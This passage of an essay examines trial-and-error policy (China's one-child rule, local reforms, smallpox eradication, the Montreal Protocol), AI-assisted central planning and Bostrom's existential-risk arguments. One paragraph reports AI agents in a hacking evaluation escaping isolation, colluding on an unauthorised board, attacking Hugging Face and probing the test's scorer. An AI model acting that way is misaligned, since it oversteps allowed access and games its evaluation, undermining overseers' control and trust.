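Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to avoid choosing a comparison country by hand. They compared China after each policy began with a "synthetic China", a weighted mixture of countries that together had resembled it beforehand. By this measure, the 1970s limits had a large effect, but the one-child rule had no statistically significant effect. Goodkind objected that South Korea, which was growing richer extraordinarily fast, made up three quarters of the mixture used to judge the one-child rule.

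He is probably right that the rule prevented some births, since he cites evidence that parents in places with double the usual fines had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children. But his larger estimate depends on a sudden rise in births for which he has little precedent. The one-child rule itself therefore probably prevented far fewer than 400 million births. Nobody can say how many fewer, because the government imposed the rule almost everywhere at once.

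Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, was an exception to China's one-child policy. It began letting couples have two children in the 1980s, and its population still grew more slowly than the country's. Despite the success of this trial, the central government kept the stricter national policy for another generation.

Part of the reason was that the people enforcing the rule also judged its results. Wang and colleagues report that in 2004 a group including almost all of China's leading demographers proposed phasing out the rule. The birth-planning commission refused to accept the low fertility recorded in the 2000 census. Its doubts had some basis, because parents and local officials hid births to escape penalties, much as officials in 1958 had reported grain that did not exist. But the commission would also have lost much of its purpose if the policy ended, and in 2006 its minister published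 the claim that the policy had prevented 400 million births.

In 1980 Chinese officials reassured the public that they could change the one-child policy if the birth rate fell too far. They ended it in 2015, and births have kept falling. India TV's *China's population falls for fourth straight year, births plunge 17% in 2025* reports that demographers now put the rate at about one child per woman, despite cash payments to parents. Ending the policy did not restore the families that people would have had without it, though the policy cannot be the whole cause of the low birth rate, since South Korea and Taiwan have similarly low rates.

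### Reform by local trial

Late in 1978, eighteen families in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided their collective's land among themselves. Each family would deliver its share of the state's grain quota and keep whatever else it grew. This was illegal, and they promised to raise the children of anyone who went to prison for it. But the harvest was good, and the provincial party leader, Wan Li, let them continue.

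Other villages copied them. About 1 per cent of China's farming teams had switched to household farming in 1979, 45 per cent in 1981 and 98 per cent in 1983. The national grain harvest rose from 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984. The state had also begun paying farmers higher prices, and the economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated in 1992 that the switch to household farming accounted for about half of the growth in crop output over those years.

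The government tested foreign investment in a similar way. In 1980 it set up special economic zones in four southern ports, including Shenzhen, where foreign companies paid lower taxes and managers could hire and dismiss workers more freely. It opened fourteen more coastal cities to foreign investment in 1984. If the zones had failed, most of the economy would have carried on as before.

Heilmann (2008) writes in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* that such trials bring local knowledge into national policy and help a government avoid "reformist leaps in the dark". They also helped reformers get past political opposition. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann (2008) describes how a series of experiments changed the rules for state-owned companies despite opposition from powerful interests.

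But the trials were often poor experiments. Officials tended to hold them in richer places, and local politicians who wanted promotion put in extra money and effort to make them succeed. A policy that worked under those conditions could easily do worse elsewhere. Popper's method requires the people running a trial to want to know whether the reform has failed, and politicians seeking promotion may not want to know.

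At a conference in Wuhan in 1987, three Chinese philosophers, Fan Dainian, Du Ruji and Ji Shu-Li, connected the reforms with Popper. According to McInnes (2002), in *Popper's Return Engagement*, they praised the leadership for giving up "utopian social engineering" in favour of Popper's piecemeal kind, but did not mention what Popper called the closed society.

They could also have mentioned the one-child policy, which was still in force. China's legislature approved the rules for the first special economic zones on 26 August 1980, and the party issued its letter on family size thirty days later. The same leaders tested their economic policy in a few towns but applied their population policy to nearly everyone.

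### Smallpox and the ozone layer

In 2014 *The Economist* ranked the one-child policy fourth among actions that had slowed global warming, after the Montreal Protocol, hydroelectric power and nuclear power. The policy's rank depended on a disputed estimate of how many births it had prevented. The Montreal Protocol's effect is much better established, and it is one of two worldwide efforts that show what deliberate action can achieve.

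The other is the eradication of smallpox. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, the year the Great Leap began. Progress was slow until 1967, when 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching the disease and the WHO began a larger campaign. The WHO planned to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in every affected country. If each patient would infect five others in a population without immunity, each infects only one on average when 80 per cent of people are immune. With slightly more immunity, the disease should die out.

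The campaign's managers soon revised this plan. In December 1966 the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine in eastern Nigeria, so he looked for smallpox patients and vaccinated the people around them. He stopped the outbreak although much of the population remained unvaccinated. In parts of India, smallpox persisted even after vaccination had passed 80 per cent, because the unprotected people lived close together. The WHO made Foege's method central to the campaign, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

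Foege's method depended on hearing about every case. In India the campaign paid a reward to anyone who reported one, and raised the reward as cases became rarer. This gave villagers an incentive to report the kind of bad news that officials in the Great Leap had every reason to hide. But in the campaign's last years, some teams in India and Bangladesh vaccinated people by force.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

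The most important decision in the Montreal Protocol may have been to allow for mistakes in its limits. The treaty required countries to review the limits at least every four years, using new scientific assessments. A two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list without every country having to ratify a new treaty. In 1990 countries agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Poorer countries got more time, and money to help them switch.

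Scientists could check what governments reported under the Montreal Protocol by measuring gases in the atmosphere, which can reveal production missing from official statistics. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the finding became public.

### Scale or silence

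The campaigns against smallpox and CFCs had narrow aims, results that outsiders could check, and managers who expected to revise their methods. The Great Leap had none of these. The one-child policy is harder to classify, because it also had a narrow, measurable target. But the leaders wanted fewer births mainly to make China rich, and they could not learn from birth counts whether the policy was doing that. They had promised to change course if necessary, but gave no one outside the government the power to make them do it.

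A campaign with a narrow aim and a measurable result can still fail. The WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, counted cases as it did for smallpox, and gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. Mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and there was no vaccine. The failure cost money and reduced public trust somewhat, but the WHO could admit it and go back to controlling the disease. Changing course like this is easier when a campaign has not reorganised the rest of society.

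China's Great Leap and one-child policy both covered a huge country whose rulers punished opponents, so it is difficult to tell how much of the damage came from the size of the plans and how much from the lack of criticism. The local trials help somewhat to separate the two, because they took place under the same party and with the same censored press. Their better results suggest that testing policies locally helps even in a dictatorship, although a harvest is also quicker and easier to check than a population forecast.

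In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, jailed opponents and censored the newspapers. Officials with quotas to fill then sterilised about 8 million people in the year to March 1977, many of them under pressure. Gandhi lost an election that month, and fewer than a million people had the operation the following year. Voters had other reasons to dismiss her, but they stopped the campaign within two years, whereas China's one-child policy lasted thirty-five years.

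The most direct test of Popper's view would be a government that tried to rebuild a whole society while its critics remained free to speak and its voters free to remove it, but the comparison includes no such case. Popper would have expected this, since he thought such a project could not survive open opposition. But such a case would also be missing if voters never wanted the project, and a handful of cases chosen for their famous outcomes cannot show which explanation is right.

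## Whether computers and AI solve the knowledge problem, 1967 to 2026

The officials who set China's grain quotas in 1959 worked from paper reports. During the 1960s, some socialist economists came to expect computers to do such work far better. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange replied "so what's the trouble?" to the objection that nobody could solve the equations of a whole economy. He wrote that a computer would solve them in less than a second, and he called the market a computing device from before the electronic age.

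Lange also thought the market was a poor computer, because prices can swing without settling. The tin example from the calculation debate shows how. Suppose mines need a year to change their output, so they always produce the amount that suited last year's price. If that price was 60 crowns, they deliver 1,000 tonnes, and factories will buy that much only at 50. The next year the mines deliver 800 tonnes, which sell for 60. The price alternates between 50 and 60 and never reaches 55, where supply and demand would balance. A computer could find 55 without making any miner rich or poor. But after a few such years, some mine owners would expect the price to recover and keep their output up, which would dampen the swings.

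Lange was more cautious than his remark about the single second suggests. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that a computer's forecasts of consumer demand would still have to be confirmed in actual markets. He wanted computers used mainly to plan long-term investment. He argued that today's prices are a poor guide to such investment because it changes what people want, as the television industry created demand for television sets. He proposed that planners choose an objective, such as the largest possible rise in national income over some period, and let a computer work out "shadow prices". With that objective, the shadow price of steel is how much more national income could rise if the planners had one more tonne.

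### Soviet and Chilean networks

The Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for economic planning in 1962. The CIA set up a task force in response, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, but the Soviet government balked at the price, which would be more than a trillion dollars in today's money. The network also would not have corrected bad data that people entered. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) cites a 1973 book on Soviet planning in which a researcher complains that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent on modelling.

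Chile went further in 1972, when Salvador Allende's socialist government launched Cybersyn, a computerised system for running the national economy, drawing on the ideas of the British management theorist Stafford Beer. Factories sent in figures by telex, and Martinelli reports that the designers also meant to sample the public's needs so that planners could adjust production. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex machines to direct the lorries that were still running. But handling a strike is a particular problem, of a kind Hayek was willing to leave to governments. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn whether it could run an economy well in ordinary times.

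### What a complete plan would cost to compute

Planners worried early on that calculating a plan would take too long. Paul Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1988) repeats a Soviet economist's estimate that the world's whole population would need millions of years to solve the equations for a plan of Ukraine alone. Computers have made that comparison obsolete, but the work of solving the equations still grows much faster than the economy.

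The American statistician Cosma Shalizi explained why in his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The essay discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet mathematicians who hoped to plan the economy by computer. It examines linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented for industrial planning. Planners give each product a weight for how much they value one more unit of it. They also list the available resources and how much of each resource every product uses. A computer then looks for the mix of products with the highest total value that the available resources can produce.

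For the best methods Shalizi knew of, the number of steps is at worst proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε)

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of limits (such as the supply of steel), and ε is the error that the planners will accept. If *m* grows in step with *n*, the time grows as *n* to the power of 3.5. A problem 1,000 times as large therefore takes 1,000 to the power of 3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long.

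The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi supposed that a computer could plan that many quantities in one second, which would take a machine roughly a decade more advanced than the desktops of 2012. But a coat in Smolensk doesn't help someone who is cold in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, the planners have 12 billion quantities to choose. Computing time grows much faster than the number of quantities, so the same computer would need about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

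Accepting a rougher plan barely helps, because the error enters the formula only through a logarithm. Planners who accept an error of one in a hundred instead of one in a million still need a third of the computing time. Shalizi also knew of no way to compute the right prices faster than computing the whole plan. Fixed costs make planning even harder, because no general method can quickly solve large problems with many of them. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, needs a crew and a runway whether it carries five passengers or two hundred.

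Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years depends on the algorithms that people have found so far. If the time grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, the planners would have their answer in under 17 minutes, though Shalizi saw no good reason to expect such an algorithm. He also pointed out that the proofs that markets reach the best outcome fail when there are fixed costs, so a planner could match a real market without a perfect plan. His calculation is therefore a strong argument against promises of the best possible plan for everything, but a weaker one against promises of a moderately good plan.

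Planners could also divide the economy into parts, give each part its own computer, and ignore most of the links between the parts. Shalizi observed that each part would then be very much like a firm. The parts would still compete for the same workers and materials, so they would need some way to coordinate, such as exchange at prices.

### Cockshott and Cottrell's labour certificates

Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, whose 1993 account of the calculation debate criticised both sides, think modern computers make central planning feasible. In their scheme, as Martinelli describes it, planners record how many hours of labour go into each product. Workers receive a certificate for every hour they work and spend the certificates on whatever they like. Planners adjust production according to what people buy, while managers look for the methods that use the least labour.

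Cockshott had argued in 1990 that the computing time would grow only slightly faster than the number of products, because each product uses just a few of the others directly. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that Cockshott had solved a much easier problem. Suppose a plan includes 500 locomotives, each needing 80 tonnes of steel. A computer can quickly work out that the country needs 40,000 tonnes of steel, how much coal the steelworks will burn, and so on back to the mines. But these calculations don't determine whether 500 is the right number of locomotives or whether some parts should be aluminium.

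Shalizi had read Cockshott's 1990 paper but not the book in which Cockshott and Cottrell set out the whole scheme. Their scheme offers answers to these questions by using sales to guide what to make and labour hours to guide how to make it. Using sales is reasonable for goods already in the shops, but using labour hours is open to Mises's old objection that they leave out the scarcity of materials.

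Shalizi accepted that planning works when the planners have good data, a clear objective and a small enough problem, and he expected them to handle larger problems as computing power grew. Large companies already plan a great deal. Shalizi quoted the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green. If computers keep getting better at planning, planning within firms might cover more of the economy.

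### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

The economist Daron Acemoglu asked in the title of a 2023 article whether "AI-enabled centralized control" would work. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig later built a formal model of the question in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and argue that such AI would weaken Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into something people can copy and send, and by letting a central office process much more of it.

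One of their examples is a chain of cafés. A local manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this effort, because nobody can list in advance what she ought to learn. How hard she tries depends on what she expects to gain. If she owns the café, she can leave the chain and run it alone, so headquarters has to offer her a good share of the profits. If headquarters owns the café, she can't take it with her, so she has less bargaining power and less reason to learn.

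The model divides the profits by a rule called the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. With two managers and headquarters, there are six orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because managers can work together only through headquarters. In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two she joins last, and what she adds does not depend on who owns the cafés.

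Who should own the cafés depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which the yield of a manager's extra effort grows when headquarters runs her café together with others. The local autonomy, α, is the fraction of her effort's ordinary yield that she would get without headquarters. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns the café, so central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Central ownership then also produces more in total, because headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés.

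The result is different if the manager can't pass on her knowledge. Headquarters may own the ovens, but it can't run a café well without knowing the neighbourhood, so owning several cafés gives it no advantage in bargaining with any one manager. Its ownership still deprives the manager of her fallback, so total output is higher if she owns the café. This is Hayek's argument in the model's terms. AI undermines it if headquarters can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from sales records, or extract an experienced worker's methods from transcripts of her work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think both are increasingly possible. They note that a shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer loves peppermint ice cream, and that Walmart can now learn such things from its tills.

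But headquarters also needs time to consider what it has learned. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can take only *K* of them into account at once. Assuming that the cafés are alike, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership produces more if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and α equal to 0.2, the bracket on the right is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can handle only five cafés at once, *N*/*K* is 2 and the threshold is about 2.49, so coordination has to make a manager's effort about two and a half times as productive. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24, so coordination has to make that effort only about a quarter more productive.

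The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is 2 and headquarters can handle five cafés, the formula doesn't determine who should own them, because headquarters' stronger incentive might still make it the better owner.

The model also treats knowledge as something the manager can hand over. But a neighbourhood's tastes change, and a manager who no longer profits from noticing may stop looking. Headquarters could watch the sales figures, but it wouldn't learn from them that customers have started asking for something the café doesn't sell. AI could also carry knowledge outwards from headquarters, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that cheap access to that knowledge could make independent cafés viable where they were not before. They still expect central control to prevail wherever coordination matters enough.

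### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation mainly in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell shop managers when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Its central buyers, not its store managers, decided what each store stocked. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share of the retail sector rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

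These figures fit the model, but they also fit several other explanations. Large chains can bargain for lower prices from suppliers, and cheap imports favour firms that buy in bulk. A bigger national share also does not mean that shoppers have fewer choices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains opening shops in new places, and a town that gains a branch of a national chain may have more competition than before. Most of the evidence also concerns satellites, tills and databases, and dates from years before anyone had AI that could do a manager's job.

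The nearest thing to a direct test was a small one in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a little shop, choosing the stock and setting the prices. The shop lost money, and the model made some comically bad decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that one can imagine a later version doing much better, and that past trends need not hold for more powerful AI.

Even if the evidence were stronger, it would be about centralisation within firms. Walmart takes many decisions away from its store managers, but its customers can leave for competing shops, whereas a national planning board would have no such rivals.

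### More machines, more to keep track of

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that would keep decisions local. People may remain better at reading a face or handling a rare case with little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions without waiting for Earth. Laws may require a human doctor or judge, and people may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

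One of the forces could grow instead, because AI systems at the edges of an economy also act, and each new thing they do is something else for the centre to take into account. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Suppose AI doubles the number of cafés that headquarters can handle from five to ten, but also makes cafés so easy to run that their number doubles from ten to twenty. Under Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula, the threshold for λ falls only from 2.49 to 2 × (1 + 0.2 × 21/19), or about 2.44, so headquarters gains almost nothing from doubling its capacity.

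Shalizi's formula implies that a plan for the whole economy would take about 11 times as long to compute if AI agents doubled the number of products, services and places it must distinguish. A planner could try to forbid the new activity to keep the economy simple, but then people would lose whatever was useful in it.

Planners also depend on honest reports. Shalizi thought there was no good mathematical remedy for people who lie about what they have and what they can produce. Modern sensors help with this. A satellite that measured the greenness of China's fields in 1958 would have given the leaders an independent check on harvest reports. But satellites can't measure everything a planner needs to know, and people learn to satisfy whatever a sensor measures.

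A planner who replaced human managers with machines could not assume that the machines' reports were honest. Davidson (2024), who is otherwise sceptical of planning, wrote in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that machines "are simply not opportunistic", but events in 2026 make this hard to maintain. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. Soviet managers did something similar when they studied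 how the ministry measured output and made chandeliers heavier to suit it. One incident in an artificial test does not show how often such agents would deceive a planner.

### Knowledge that has to be made

Several of Hayek's defenders think AI does not answer his later argument, that competition creates knowledge as well as passing it on. Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If someone asked how much you would pay for a can of sparkling water, you would probably have no answer. You would find out at an airport, when you had to choose between buying a can for $1.99 and filling your bottle free at a fountain. Your answer would be different on a hot day after a five-mile walk.

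A planner with enough data might still guess quite well. Shops forecast sales of cold drinks from the weather without knowing what any particular customer will decide at the till. The argument against planning is more persuasive for products that nobody has sold before. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 despite objections from the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a cassette player that could not record, but people came to want one partly because it existed.

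Lange made the same point about television sets but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought planners should direct investment because present prices reveal little about future wants. Cosmos Institute thinks entrepreneurs should direct it because nobody else knows about those wants either. The case for entrepreneurs is better because they can try an idea without first persuading a planner, as McLean did with his containers. It doesn't depend on their guessing more accurately, since most new products fail. Lange's planners could run trials too, if they let people they disagreed with try ideas with public money.

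Martinelli argues that an AI system could not be an entrepreneur, even in principle. He distinguishes reactive agents, which find ways to reach a goal someone has given them, from proactive agents, which create new goals. A chess computer is reactive because it can choose its moves but can't decide to go for a walk by the lake. Martinelli also considers AI systems and governments reactive, because their goals come from programmers, users or voters. He concludes that only individual people can be proactive, and so only they can be entrepreneurs.

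His own examples weaken this conclusion. An entrepreneur buys gold because she expects inflation, or launches a device that controls washing machines remotely. He describes these as new goals, but they are also ways to pursue an old one, making a profit. An AI system told to make a profit could choose them for the same reason. If so, there would be more entrepreneurs, but that would not help a central planner much, because a thousand AI systems each backing a different product would be a market.

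Some of the sceptics' claims about what AI cannot do are also out of date. Davidson relied on research suggesting that language models cannot generalise beyond their training data. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about half a per cent when the test came out. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a new model had scored 62.7 per cent under its standard conditions. A system that can do this is doing more than repeating its training data. But a designer chose the aim of each environment, so the test does not measure whether a system can find an aim worth having.

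Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems still fall short here. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Programmers could write far more code without finding much more that people wanted to use. This supports Hayek's view of competition, though only for now, since AI systems have improved quickly at other things people recently thought were beyond them.

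Davidson makes another argument that would hold even with better AI. He takes it from the American economist Murray Rothbard, a student of Mises, who asked why one firm does not grow until it owns everything. A car maker that builds its own engines can check its costs against what other firms charge for engines. If it bought up every engine maker, it would have no outside price to compare. Davidson also cites General Motors, which discovered during a downturn in 1924 that it had no reliable figures for its car sales. This example is weak, because a computer in every showroom would have fixed the problem. Rothbard's argument is stronger, and it limits how far anyone can extend Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. Headquarters can judge whether coordination has made ten cafés more profitable because other firms also run cafés, buy flour and rent premises. If headquarters owned the whole economy,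 it would have to decide for itself what everything was worth.

### Who sets the objective

Lange wanted planners to begin by choosing an objective, and no later author has found a way for the computer to choose it for them. Kantorovich's method requires weights on the products but doesn't supply them. Shalizi pointed out that no human planner could have real preferences about billions of goods in thousands of places, so the planner would have to make up most of the weights. Voters could choose between summaries of rival plans, but officials would fill in the details, which also involve choices about who gets what.

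AI could make it easier for planners to learn what people want. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Cosmos Institute quotes, thinks an AI system could embody the preferences and knowledge of many people, or even everyone, in a way no human planner could. Such a system might interview each citizen at length and produce a billion weights that matched the answers quite well. Planners would then no longer have to invent their numbers, which was Shalizi's complaint, but they would still have to decide how much one citizen's wishes should count against another's. People also answer such questions badly about things they have not lived with, as Sony's surveys about a cassette player showed.

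Cosmos Institute makes a related point about machine learning, that "a reward function can't evaluate its own weights". A reward function is a formula engineers use to train some AI systems by scoring how well they do. If a system is scored on raising national income, its score can't show that people would rather have had more free time. Engineers can add free time to the formula, or let the system revise the formula's weights by some further standard, but someone still has to choose how much free time is worth or what that standard should be.

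In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, everyone agrees on what counts as output and the parties bargain only over their shares, so it doesn't address the broader question of where humanity should go. If AI does what they expect, a government that had chosen a direction could pursue it with far less of the waste that Mises and Hayek predicted. OpenAI's account of its own progress suggests a similar division between choosing goals and pursuing them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and added that "people still set our research priorities".

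Greater efficiency would help if the direction was good, but otherwise it would bring people to the wrong place sooner. Shalizi thought that even a plan that everyone had agreed on and officials carried out perfectly would leave many people unhappy, because they had only guessed at what they wanted. These people would need some way to make the planners notice and change the plan.

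## Extinction risk as an objection to trial and error, 2002 to 2022

People can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it. If one of Popper's examples of piecemeal reform, such as unemployment insurance, goes wrong, a society can notice what went wrong and try something else. A nuclear war, or an epidemic designed to kill everyone, might leave nobody alive to do so.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named dangers of this kind, defining an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought humanity had probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the rare impact of a large asteroid or comet. People had learned to deal with danger through long experience of wild animals, epidemics and wars, which had always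 left survivors to pass on the lessons. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Governments would have to foresee new dangers and act before anything had gone wrong, accepting the moral and economic costs.

Extinction risk is a problem for Hayek as well as Popper, because Hayek's account of how good rules spread depends on many separate groups. If a disaster reaches everyone, there is no surviving group to copy.

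### A hundred trials at 1 per cent

Suppose a society keeps trying new things, and each trial has an independent 1 per cent chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving *n* trials is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below one half at the 69th trial and is about 37 per cent after 100. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent per trial raises the chance of surviving 100 trials to about 90 per cent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 is again about 37 per cent.

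The calculation assumes that the risk never changes, so nobody gets safer with practice, and that ruin is complete. It also assumes that each trial brings a fresh risk, which is often false. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Suppose the scientists had put the chance at 1 per cent. Whether air burns under such conditions is a fixed fact, so the first test would carry nearly all the risk, and repeating it safely 99 times would add hardly any. Before the first test, their chance of surviving all 100 would be about 99 per cent. The 37 per cent figure applies to risks that return each time, such as a false alarm starting a nuclear war.

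Teller's worry also shows how people can catch a mistake before making it. Popper liked to say that people, unlike animals, can let their theories die in their place. In this case, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's design, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not burn.

But calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the new hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, or 8 million at most. It exploded with the force of 15 million. The scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thought it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

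Nobody knows whether 1 per cent is close to the real risk of any trial. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he presented this as a subjective opinion. Our long survival is some evidence that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe us out in the next century, but it is little evidence about the new dangers we create, which Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* described as "threats we have no track record of surviving".

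The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. Writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he argued that people are too weak to build a weapon that would kill everyone and strong enough to recover from their other errors. If he is right, trial and error could continue even after the worst mistake, though no reformer could defend the loss of life. But Fuller has no better evidence from the past than Bostrom has, and the case for caution holds even if there is only a small chance that Fuller is wrong.

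### Evolution and the singleton

Bostrom also worried that humanity could gradually lose what it values. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he attacked what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far produced minds, knowledge and prosperity. He imagined a future in which people can copy their minds into computers and outsource mental tasks. A mind that outsources arithmetic, language and finally its own decisions to specialists is more efficient than one that keeps all its abilities, so competition might eventually produce a rich and busy society with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but have given up friendship, music and play because these reduce output.

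This could happen without anyone robbing anyone else. As an invented example, suppose that people who make time for what they enjoy own 99 per cent of all wealth, and that their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. People who only work own the other 1 per cent, which grows by 3 per cent a year. After about 470 years the two groups own equal amounts, and after another 470 the people who only work own 99 per cent. The people who enjoy life are still far richer than when they started. Bostrom accepted that such people might survive in undiminished numbers, but he still called the outcome a disaster, because the others would have used resources that could have supported better lives.

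Someone who cares mainly about people's freedom to live as they choose may find that outcome tolerable. Bostrom's other reasons for not leaving the matter to the market are harder to dismiss. The more productive group might seize the others' property or influence governments to pass laws in its favour. Tastes might drift from one generation to the next. Even if everyone wants there to be joyful lives in the future, one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so too few people will contribute.

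A single country could tax pure work and subsidise play, but countries that did not would outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine or a stable alliance of states, for example. He thought it could let people experiment, because it would keep the power to step in later. He did not claim that evolution would probably go wrong if people left it alone, and he admitted that a singleton might become a global and permanent oppressive regime.

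A singleton that relied on taxes and a few prohibitions would partly resemble Hayek's ideal lawmaker, who sets rules and leaves people to their own purposes. But Bostrom's rules have to produce a particular result, the survival of lives worth living, so somebody has to decide which lives those are. If the decision is wrong, there is no rival country where people live differently and do better, and nowhere to flee. The survival arithmetic applies to this remedy too. A world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding that for a century.

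### The urn of inventions

In 2019 Bostrom gave another reason to consider world government. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is an atomic bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

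The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them.

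An example with invented numbers shows why ordinary policing would not be enough. If a billion people could make a city-destroying bomb and one in a million of them wanted to, there would be 1,000 attempts, and police who stopped 99 per cent would miss ten. Civilization could survive the loss of ten cities, but if the weapon were a virus that could kill billions from a single release, police would have to stop every attacker. Bostrom thought that to be able to deal with such inventions, civilization would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before anyone had invented the weapon.

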